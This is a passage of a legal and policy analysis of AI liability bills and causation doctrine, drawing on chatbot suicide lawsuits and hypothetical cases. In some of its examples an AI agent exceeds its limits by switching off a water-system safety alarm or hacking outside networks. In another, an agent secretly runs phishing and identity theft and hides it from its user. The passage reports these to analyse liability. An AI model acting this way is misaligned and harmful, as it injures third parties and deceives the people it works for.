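*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's short summary published with the bill, applies the threshold to the model and describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The difference could decide whether the law applies to some of the most capable systems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used less computation than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. The summary's version would exclude those models, while the bill's version would cover them if Anthropic had ever conducted a training run above the threshold. Neither version would cover a company that built an equally dangerous model without ever conducting such a run.

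A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, closes this gap by defining a frontier developer as a company that has conducted a large enough training run *or* develops a frontier model. It also sets no minimum number of victims, so the householders in the flooded street could sue under it. But because it is a products liability law, they would have to prove that the model was defective.

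This second bill does shift one causal question onto the developer. A developer who argues that somebody else altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm must prove both points. By then the claimant will normally have linked the harm to the model, so the rule helps when the developer blames a third party but not when the claimant cannot show that a model was involved.

Developers would also have to keep records for at least six years, including logs of how the model behaved. Those logs could be valuable evidence of causation. In the flood case, they might contain the command that switched off the alarm. If the developer fails to produce them, the court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming they were unfavourable to the developer, but only on the factors that bear on whether the model was defective. The court could not assume from a missing log that the model gave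 the command.

### The other proposals compared

The table compares the ARCH Act with a federal products liability bill, a New Jersey chatbot bill, and three proposals in Congress about harm from AI agents. "No reported change" means that published accounts of a proposal mention no special rule on causation.

| Proposal and status in December 2026 | Who is liable | What triggers liability | Harms covered | Proof of causation | Who may sue |
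|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act: model bill for states | Frontier developers in the chain of development | Catastrophic harm, without fault or defect | Four kinds of catastrophe | Claimant proves it | Victims, classes, state attorney general |
| AI LEAD Act: Senate bill, sent to committee | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a defect | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Claimant proves it; court may infer it in some design cases | Individuals, classes, federal and state attorneys general |
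| AI Agent Accountability Act: Senate bill | Developers and operators of agents | Recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards | Damage and loss from hacking | No reported change | Federal and state attorneys general; other claimants not reported |
| CLAIM Act: House discussion draft | Developers of agents | Harm by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Harm to third parties | No reported change | People harmed |
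| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Developers | A model's unintended action | Harm to third parties | No reported change | Not reported |
| New Jersey A5607: in Assembly committee | Chatbot providers | A products liability claim | Harm from chatbots | No reported change | Not reported |

Congress had not enacted any of the federal proposals by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

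### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (*S. 2937*, 2025) would create a federal products liability law for AI. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It would cover almost any software that makes or helps make decisions, not just frontier models.

A claimant could win by proving that the developer carelessly designed the system or carelessly failed to give adequate warnings, that the system did not meet an express promise, or that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed. Only the last of these is strict liability. In every case, the claimant must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the carelessness, broken promise or defect was a proximate cause of the harm.

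The bill covers a much broader range of harms than the ARCH Act, including financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". The customer defrauded by an AI sales agent in Ramakrishnan's example could have a claim under this bill.

The bill also treats a model's dispositions as part of its design, which it defines to include the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that nobody had designed its chatbot to agree with users too readily. A patient who sued over careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as training the model to give franker answers. The bill waives this requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*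 notes that the bill does not expressly define this term. The patient would still have to prove that a franker answer would have led them to see a doctor earlier.

Section 101(b)(3) does ease the proof of causation. It lets a court infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes are not solely responsible for it. The householders in the flooded street might benefit, because a well-designed agent does not ordinarily switch off a safety alarm to keep a pump running. The late diagnoses do not meet the first condition, because people often put off seeing a doctor even when no defective product is involved. The clause also refers only to claims of careless design, so a claimant who sued under strict liability might not be able to use it.

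The time limit suits harms that are slow to trace better than the ARCH Act's does. Claimants have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, claimants can sue the deployer instead.

Lawyers who advise businesses have criticised the bill. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects causation to be a particular challenge, along with identifying a defect at the time of sale in a system that keeps learning. The firm also questions whether it is fair to apply the law to harm that occurred before its enactment. The bill's findings state that several teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them. Bexis (2025), a blogger on product liability, objects to basing a federal law on such findings when no court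 had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases. Even if Congress adopted the findings, each family would still have to prove what caused its own child's death.

Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar terms in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026. Developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would go well beyond existing liability law, which the Trump administration prefers.

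### Bills about AI agents

Three of the proposals respond to the hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. They target agents that act against outsiders.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. On 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley planned to introduce the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the two senators had already introduced it.

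Under the US bill on AI agent liability described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Both tests require fault, so a developer whose reasonable safeguards failed would not be liable. Hawley told the hearing that responsibility should fall on people who make such a product "in a reckless kind of way".

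Representative Lori Trahan's proposal would go further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That makes it strict in the full sense. She released it in October 2026 as a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes its purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm. Removing the fault requirement would do that for anyone who can trace the harm to an agent. Neither article mentions a presumption of causation or any other help in proving it.

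The SAFE AI Act is a wider regulatory proposal with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This description suggests strict liability, since even a careful developer's model can do something unintended, but it leaves unclear whether reasonable care would be a defence.

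The CLAIM and SAFE drafts emphasize third parties, and the patients who were diagnosed late may not count as third parties because they were using the chatbot themselves. Even if they did, their complaint would be about a slightly too agreeable conversation, which is harder to describe as an agent's misconduct than an attack on a bank is.

### State bills

New Jersey's A5607 would expressly allow products liability claims over chatbots and set new rules on their content and on data privacy. *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that the bill's supporters trace it to a model bill by three advocacy groups, including EPIC itself. A5607's sponsors introduced it in the state Assembly on 5 October 2026. A committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Appropriations Committee.

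An ordinary products liability claim still depends on a defect, even though the bill's publicity refers to strict liability. The bill would mainly settle whether a chatbot is a product. That would remove one of a developer's defences without making causation easier to prove.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would apply products liability to AI. Some states propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised practices for managing risk. Such a safe harbour is nearly the opposite of strict liability, because a company that took the approved precautions could avoid paying even for harm it had plainly caused.

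Congress could also override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and displace state AI laws. A duty of care normally leads to liability for negligence. Such a law might prevent a state from enforcing its own version of the ARCH Act. The SAFE AI Act draft would not override stronger state laws.

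### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration also supports holding developers liable, but prefers to do so under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, adds that the president wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control.

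Under existing law, a victim would probably still have to prove negligence, even though Bessent's phrase sounds like strict liability. The main hacking law is little help because it requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

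The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm is more optimistic about existing law. He told the Senate hearing that common law principles can handle new technology, and that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair business practices could both apply. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reports. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks. He has separately argued for punitive damages.

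On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Such disclosures could help victims prove causation. A victim who learns that a particular model broke into a particular system has much of the evidence needed to trace the harm. The warning is less useful to people harmed by ordinary conversations with a model, because the developer may never notice an incident to disclose.

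## Which causal questions strict liability removes and which remain

Strict liability relieves the claimant of proving that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, but leaves the other causal questions in a negligence claim in place. How much this helps depends on how hard that proof is when the defendant has built an AI model, and on how much the claimant must still prove.

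### Whether more testing would have prevented the injury

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain, and it tells him to combine two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. The gas damages his lungs. He sues in negligence and proves that the developer tested the model for two weeks when a careful company would have taken six. The chat log shows where the advice came from. He still has to show that the missing four weeks would have made a difference, which involves four steps:

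- the extra tests would have included a question like his;
- the model would have given the dangerous answer during the test;
- the developer would then have held the model back or added a safeguard;
- that response would have stopped the answer he received.

Suppose his evidence makes each step 80 per cent likely, provided the earlier steps happened. The chance that all four would have happened is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, which falls short of the civil standard of proof. Under strict liability he would not have to prove any of the four steps, but he would have to show that the model gave him the advice and that he would not have mixed the products without it.

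Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, calls the breach-to-harm link tortious-aspect causation. On his definition, everything needed to make the conduct wrongful must have contributed to the injury. He discusses an example from the Restatements in which a man gives a loaded revolver to an eleven-year-old boy to deliver to someone else. As the boy hands it over, he drops it. The gun crushes a friend's foot and goes off, wounding the intended recipient. Giving the boy the gun was wrongful because it was loaded. The bullets contributed to the gunshot wound but not to the crushed foot, so the man is liable only for the gunshot wound.

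A bullet's effect is easy to see. In the drain case, the careless part of the conduct was the failure to run tests, so the man has to prove what the tests would have found and how the company would have reacted.

### Weil's argument and Ramakrishnan's answer

Weil treats this difficulty as a reason to adopt strict liability. In Ramakrishnan's account of the argument, AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace the causal chain through their inner workings, so a claimant may be unable to connect the missing tests to the later malfunction.

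*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent concludes that the easiest way to make money is through phishing emails and identity theft, and it hides this from the user. To recover under current law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which Weil thinks may be impossible.

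Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge the makers of opaque systems. Judges decide whether a driver was careless without understanding how the driver's brain works. In cases about car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions to release a vehicle and the fatality rate of the product line, and they could use similar evidence about AI. He accepts that proving a breach caused the harm is a somewhat more serious problem, but he notes that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of deserving claimants.

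In cases about missing warnings, for example, an injured person can rarely prove that they would have obeyed a warning they never saw, so courts often presume that they would have. Ramakrishnan also cites a 1998 federal appeal in which Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell into the sea. By the time the crew noticed he was missing, nobody had seen him for over five hours, and the captain decided not to attempt a rescue. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would probably have saved him.

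According to Ramakrishnan, this leniency is possible because a jury usually gives a single verdict on the whole claim, without separate findings on breach and causation. A judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness can therefore let a case go to the jury even if the evidence of causation is weak.

The man with the damaged lungs may therefore have a better chance than the 41 per cent figure suggests. Skipping tests is careless because it makes dangerous answers more likely, and he received a dangerous answer. A judge who followed Calabresi could let a jury decide in the man's favour. But the jury would not have to, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that Calabresi's version of the rule may be especially generous to claimants.

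Ramakrishnan then uses the same point against strict liability. If judges are lenient about causation because they have seen proof of carelessness, they may be less lenient when carelessness is no longer an issue. His concern is cases in which the model may have made no difference, such as a cyberattack the criminal might have managed without it, or the suicide of a child who was already mentally ill. Under strict liability, judges might consider the developer's carelessness without admitting it, or they might dismiss more claims for lack of causation, though he calls the second possibility speculative.

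Claimants could protect themselves by suing in both strict liability and negligence, as the family in the Maine blasting case did, unless a legislature had abolished the negligence claim. The trial judge in that case dismissed the negligence claim over causation despite the evidence of carelessness, so claimants cannot rely on courts to be lenient about causation when a defendant was careless.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

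Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, which would give claimants some of the benefits of strict liability within negligence law. A jury could reject the inference. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

He defines a malfunction in two ways. One definition covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, such as the agent's identity theft. The other covers behaviour that violates users' or outsiders' clear expectations of safety. Both would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. Courts already draw a similar inference from accidents that ordinarily result from negligence, under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself").

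Part of his reason is that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Few people outside the leading companies understand frontier models well enough to testify about them. Many of these people once worked for the companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

Some scholars object that lawsuits are useful to the public because claimants have to investigate what a company did wrong. Ramakrishnan sees merit in this objection, but he thinks it unfair to make someone with a very strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He also expects claimants to look for evidence of wrongdoing anyway, because such evidence can increase their damages.

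His proposal is about breach, and he assumes that the claimant can prove injury and causation. In practice, it would also help the claimant prove that the breach caused the harm. He reasons that after a glaring malfunction, a jury can infer that the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have detected the model's tendency, or knew about the tendency and released the model anyway. A jury that infers the first has already accepted much of what the man in the drain case would otherwise have to prove about the missing tests. The man would still have to show that he acted on the advice and that the gas injured him.

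Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would go further. It would make the developer liable, without any inference of carelessness, if the claimant proved that the system's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model could have intended or reasonably foreseen it. For torts that depend on a person's state of mind, a court would presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer from similar conduct by a human, though the developer could rebut this. The victims of the phishing agent would no longer need to identify a missing precaution, but they would still have to find out whose agent had robbed them.

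The case for a malfunction doctrine partly conflicts with the case for strict liability. In the Maine blasting case, the judges refused to apply res ipsa loquitur because even careful blasting can cause dangerous vibrations, so damage to a house is poor evidence that the blaster was careless. Supporters of strict liability for AI argue that models may do serious harm even when developers take every reasonable precaution. If they are right, a malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness than Ramakrishnan supposes. He could reply that releasing a model despite knowing of this risk may itself be careless.

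A malfunction doctrine could also make judges less willing to adopt strict liability at all. Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* reviewed about a hundred decisions and found that claimants rarely succeeded in having an activity classed as abnormally dangerous. Judges usually thought negligence law could deal with the danger, partly because claimants could already use res ipsa loquitur.

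### The evidence in the Maine blasting case

Illinois judges can give juries a standard instruction on ultrahazardous activities, an older term for abnormally dangerous activities. The instruction, in the Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, makes a blaster liable for damage "proximately caused by that activity regardless of the amount of care used". The jury can ignore the blaster's care but must still decide whether the blasting caused the damage. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, there was evidence on both sides of that question.

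The opinion in Open Casebook describes the family's evidence beyond the survey and video made before the blasting. By early spring, a beam supporting the ground floor was sagging, a new crack had opened beside the base of the chimney, and the cracks in the garage floor had widened. The mother had felt the whole house shake during two of the blasts, which it had not done when heavy machinery passed. A seismograph beside the house recorded the strongest vibration on 9 November 2004, some months before her sons noticed the damage.

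The family's expert thought the house might stand on uncontrolled fill, loose material that nobody had compacted properly. Vibrations can make such ground settle. Ordinary settling was another possible explanation, but he would have expected it before the blasting began.

The contractor could point out that its survey had already recorded cracks in the concrete floor, deterioration in one wall and a slight tilt in a retaining wall. Only six of more than a hundred blasts had exceeded the federal guideline. The expert was not certain what the house stood on, and he described blasting only as a possible cause. The contractor's lawyers argued that he had admitted he could not give an opinion on the cause of the damage, according to the Bangor Daily News' *law court to hear penobscot bridge blasting case* (2009).

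The evidence about the fill shows how much the breach-to-harm link can matter. Vibrations within the guideline are unlikely to cause even cosmetic damage to most houses, but the expert warned that they could damage a house on uncontrolled fill. In negligence, the evidence of carelessness was the six blasts that exceeded the guideline, so in theory the family had to show that those six caused the damage. If the house stood on uncontrolled fill, any of the other blasts might have caused it. Under strict liability, the family could rely on every blast. They would have to compare the house's condition with what it would have been if there had been no blasting, rather than if the blasting had been careful.

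The judges treated causation as a single issue, without separating these two comparisons, and held that the same evidence was enough for a jury to consider both claims. This fits Ramakrishnan's view that courts are often less strict about the link between breach and harm than legal theory suggests. But the ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the trial court still had to decide whether this blasting met the Restatement's test for an abnormally dangerous activity.

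The judges also relied on a 1955 ruling that claimants in Maine can prove causation in a blasting case without expert testimony. A jury can understand how an explosion 100 feet away might crack a floor. A patient who blames a chatbot for a late diagnosis would almost certainly need experts to testify about how the illness progresses, and perhaps about how the chatbot's answer affected the patient's decision to wait.

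### The injury, the system and the developer

A claimant under strict liability must first prove an injury that the rule covers. Section 519(1) of the Second Restatement covers harm to people, land and belongings, and the current text, which Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces, covers "physical harm". The damaged lungs and the flooded houses would qualify. The phishing victims have lost money, so calling AI development abnormally dangerous would probably not help them, however clearly they could trace the theft. The Rhode Island bill would probably help them more, because it covers conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, including fraud.

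Proving an injury also requires a comparison with how things were before. The family in Maine could claim only for new cracks and for the widening of cracks that already appeared in the survey. Similarly, the chatbot did not cause the late-diagnosed patient's disease, so the injury is only what the delay added, such as longer treatment or a lower chance of recovery. The patient has to separate this from what the disease would have done anyway.

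The claimant must then show that an AI system was involved. In the Maine case, the blasting was not in doubt, since the contractor had announced it and a machine had recorded the vibrations. But a company that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether it was a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. The agent in Weil's example covered its tracks, so even its user would not have known what it was doing.

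To sue, a claimant must show whose model was involved, not just that an AI system was. Ramakrishnan points out that whether the claimant can do this often depends on how the developer released the model. If customers reach it through the developer's own servers, the developer can log how they use it. If the developer publishes the weights, a criminal can run the model privately, and victims will often struggle to show that the criminal used that model rather than another. A developer is therefore less likely to face a provable claim if its model is easy to use without leaving a record.

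### Without the model, the answer or the disposition

Once the claimant has identified the model, the but-for test requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. But "it" could mean the whole model, the particular answer or action, or the disposition behind that answer. The table compares these three meanings for the drain advice and the two earlier examples, the flooded street and the late diagnosis.

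| Case | Without the model | Without the answer or action | Without the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded street | A person or an older program runs the pumps, and might also have switched off the alarm | The alarm stays on and stops the pump | A model that does not work around obstacles leaves the alarm on |
| Drain advice | The man searches the web, and finds either a warning or the same bad advice | He has no instructions to follow | There may be no general tendency, only one wrong answer |
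| Late diagnosis | The patient asks a friend, searches the web or simply waits | The patient is left with the guess that it is probably nothing | The patient receives a franker answer, and may or may not act on it |

In the flood case, all three comparisons favour the householders unless the developer can show that whoever would have run the pumps instead would have made the same mistake. The comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions in the late diagnosis case.

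Suppose 1,000 people have a symptom that needs urgent attention. Without a chatbot, 600 of them would see a doctor promptly. With the chatbot they use, 700 do. With an otherwise identical chatbot that agreed less readily, 800 would. The chatbot therefore sends 100 more people to a doctor in time than no chatbot would, but 100 fewer than the less agreeable one would. The developer will say that its product saves lives and the patients will say that its flattery causes deaths, and both will be right because they are making different comparisons.

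The first comparison leaves open whether the chatbot delayed anyone. It might have led 150 people to see a doctor sooner and delayed 50 others, which is also a net gain of 100. The 50 would have a claim even though the chatbot did more good than harm, but each would have to show that they were among the 50, which raises problems of statistical proof.

The Second Restatement imposes liability for harm "resulting from the activity". If the activity is building and releasing a model, this wording suggests comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had built or released it. That comparison usually helps claimants, because they do not have to describe a better model, but it helps the developer when people would have fared just as badly without any model.

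A developer might also argue that a criminal who used its model would otherwise have used another company's. Wright explains that a defendant is not liable for harm that would have happened anyway without any wrongful conduct, and that courts often require the defendant to prove this. He warns that this limit may not apply in the same way to all strict liability claims. If the criminal could have found the same instructions in a public library, the developer might escape liability. If the only alternative was a rival's model, and releasing that model was also wrongful, the developer could not rely on this limit.

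### The kind of harm that made the activity dangerous

Section 519(2) of the Second Restatement limits strict liability to the kind of harm whose possibility makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Strict liability for blasting, for example, covers cracks from vibration but not the scratch left when a lorry carrying explosives to a building site scrapes a parked car.

How this limit applies to AI depends on why a court or legislature considered the activity abnormally dangerous. If the concern was that agents may attack or disable essential services, the flooded street has a good chance of qualifying, because an agent overrode a safety control in a water system. The drain advice and the late diagnoses probably do not qualify, even if the plaintiffs can prove conclusively that the model caused the harm. A court that described the danger more broadly, as models behaving in ways their developers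 cannot predict, might include all three.

Claimants' best argument for calling AI development abnormally dangerous is the risk of catastrophe, but a court that accepts it may limit strict liability to catastrophes and events that resemble them. If claimants point to everyday injuries instead, they will find it harder to show that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

The first Restatement, in 1938, limited liability to harm resulting "from that which makes the activity ultrahazardous", so the dangerous feature of the activity had to contribute to the injury. Wright thinks the Second Restatement was wrong to change this, because an injury can be of the right kind even if the dangerous feature did not contribute to it.

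Wright shows this by changing the revolver example. The revolver lands on the friend's foot but does not go off. The pain makes the friend pull the trigger of his own pistol, and the bullet hits the person meant to receive the revolver. The injury is a gunshot wound, the kind of harm that makes it dangerous to give a child a loaded gun. But the bullets in the revolver played no part, and an unloaded revolver would have had the same effect. Under a rule that considers only the kind of harm, the man who handed over the revolver would be liable. Wright thinks a court would almost certainly find him not liable.

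Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a court decides that a model is abnormally dangerous because it can break into computer networks. A criminal uses it only to correct the spelling in an email, attaches malicious software he bought elsewhere, and brings down a hospital's network. The risk of this kind of harm is why the court called the model abnormally dangerous, and the criminal may have needed the spelling corrected to fool the staff. Read literally, the Second Restatement's rule could make the developer liable. Under the 1938 wording, the developer would not be liable, because the model's ability to break into networks played no part in the attack.

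Wright's rule gives a sensible result for the hospital, but it would make harms from dispositions harder to prove. If the dangerous feature is a disposition, the claimant has to show that the disposition contributed to the injury, not just that the model did. The patient would have to prove that the chatbot's excessive agreement, not just its answer, led to the delay. This requirement resembles the breach-to-harm link, except that the patient compares the model with one that lacks the disposition instead of with whatever a careful developer would have released. The patient could avoid this comparison under the Second Restatement's wording, but the kind-of-harm limit might still defeat the claim.

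### Acts of other people

A developer may admit that its model was involved but argue that someone else's act broke the connection between the model and the injury, an argument that Section 522 of the Second Restatement bars in many cases. Liability continues even if the harm came about through an animal, a force of nature, or another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct, as vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) explains. If a water company carelessly gives an agent more control over its pumps than the agent needs, the developer cannot escape liability by blaming the water company.

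The section leaves open how to treat intentional acts. This is a large gap for AI, because many of the worst predicted harms involve criminals or terrorists deliberately using a model.

The Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978) concerned a deliberate explosion. In December 1973, four men broke into an explosives store north of Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide a theft they had committed there a day or two before. The store held about 80,000 pounds of explosives, and the blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. The companies that leased and operated the store argued that they should not have to pay for a crime committed by thieves.

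The court held the companies strictly liable. Intruders had broken in at least six times before, and the companies knew it. The judges did not think it highly extraordinary for thieves to destroy a building to cover up a theft. Storing explosives is also dangerous precisely because they can explode, so it did not matter that nobody had foreseen how this explosion would start. The judges preferred to place the loss on the businesses that had created the risk for their own benefit, rather than on uninvolved neighbours.

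This reasoning would help people harmed by a stolen model. If a developer knows that hackers are trying to copy a model that can attack power grids, and a thief uses the copy to attack one, the attack is the kind of harm that made the model dangerous. The argument is weaker when a developer releases a general-purpose model and a customer uses it for a crime. Stored explosives can do harm in one obvious way, whoever sets them off, but a customer decides how to use a general-purpose model. The Alaska court also applied a special rule for explosives instead of the Second Restatement's six factors, so other courts need not extend its decision to AI.

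Commentary in Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* treats blasting as the model case for strict liability partly because it causes harm "essentially on its own", usually to people who had no part in it. An agent that attacks a stranger's computer without instructions fits this description fairly well, but a chatbot that gives bad advice does not, because the advice does no physical harm until somebody acts on it.

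When the person who acts on the advice is also the victim, the developer may have a further defence. The Illinois Courts' instruction contains an optional exception for people who actually know the dangers of an activity and voluntarily take part in it or expose themselves to it. The man with the blocked drain did not know that the two products would produce a poisonous gas, so a developer would have to argue that he knew chatbots in general give dangerous advice. An on-screen warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might support that argument. The defence would not work against a neighbour who breathed the same gas and had never used the chatbot.

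## How causation has been contested in lawsuits and incidents so far

The fullest records of harm linked to AI come from lawsuits over the suicides of chatbot users and from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In both, logs usually show which model was involved and what it did, but leave open whether the harm would have happened anyway and who should be held responsible for other people's part in it.

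### The death of Sewell Setzer

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024. He had begun using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed nearly all of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused Sewell's death. The parties later settled, so no jury decided the question either.

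According to the complaint, Sewell grew withdrawn within months, left the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the chatbots diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell's parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and wrote to the character he talked to most, which urged him to "come home" to it moments before he died.

The messages show which product he was using, what it wrote and when, but not whether he would have lived without it. At trial, the company could have presented his diagnosed disorder as a separate cause of his death, and his mother could have presented it as an effect of the app, since his decline began after he started using it.

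The judge treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from its design, not for claims that arose from ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of an age check or a way to exclude indecent content. The judge wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That statement doesn't address whether the conversations caused the death. Even the link between the design and the conversations might have been hard to prove. Until August 2024 the app was rated for children of twelve and over, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let Sewell in.

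Garcia also claimed that the company should have warned her, and that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not alleged that she habitually monitored his technology or read warnings. The judge knew of no authority that required her to allege this. At trial she could have pointed out that she and his father had already sent him to a therapist and confiscated his phone.

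In Florida, a defendant is liable for someone else's suicide only if it had a legal duty to prevent it, as a hospital may have towards a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. The judge relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce it. This allowed the negligence claim to proceed but did not settle whether Sewell's own act broke the causal link between the chatbot and his death.

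The claims against Google raised the different causal question of how much Google contributed, which a chat log does not help answer. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. The judge held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly helping Character Technologies.

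### The death of Adam Raine

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their complaint alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam.

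OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its answer that November. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* quotes the company's argument that reading them in full shows that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither side's count proves much about causation. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide, so the parents' total may include some of the replies that OpenAI cites in its defence.

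OpenAI's second argument, PC Gamer reports, was that the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The company's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This argument could succeed even if ChatGPT contributed to his death, because it concerns who should bear responsibility. But OpenAI will struggle to call the use unforeseeable, since the 200 flags show that its own software repeatedly detected it.

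In March 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* still included the suit among current cases, along with one that the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin filed in November 2025.

### Whether strict liability would have changed the two cases

Garcia had already claimed strict liability for a defective design, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains, so she had to argue that the app was a product and that it was defective. If the law had classed releasing the chatbot as an abnormally dangerous activity, she would not have needed to argue either point or prove what an age check or a warning would have achieved.

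The defendants could still have argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, because that defence does not depend on whether they were careful. The judge was not prepared to accept that defence at such an early stage.

Under strict liability, Garcia would still have had to prove that her son would not have died without the chatbot. His own act would also have remained an issue, because a judge who no longer had to decide duty could consider much the same facts under scope of liability. The Second Restatement leaves open how to treat intentional acts. The judge would also have had to decide whether suicide is among the harms that make releasing a chatbot abnormally dangerous.

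Strict liability would change the dispute in *Raine* even less. OpenAI could make both its arguments almost word for word, because neither depends on whether it took care. The parents would no longer have to prove that the design was careless, but that may be the strongest part of their case. A jury that hears about the 200 flags may also be more willing to believe that ChatGPT contributed to the death. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants might lose this leniency under strict liability.

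### AI agents that broke into outside systems

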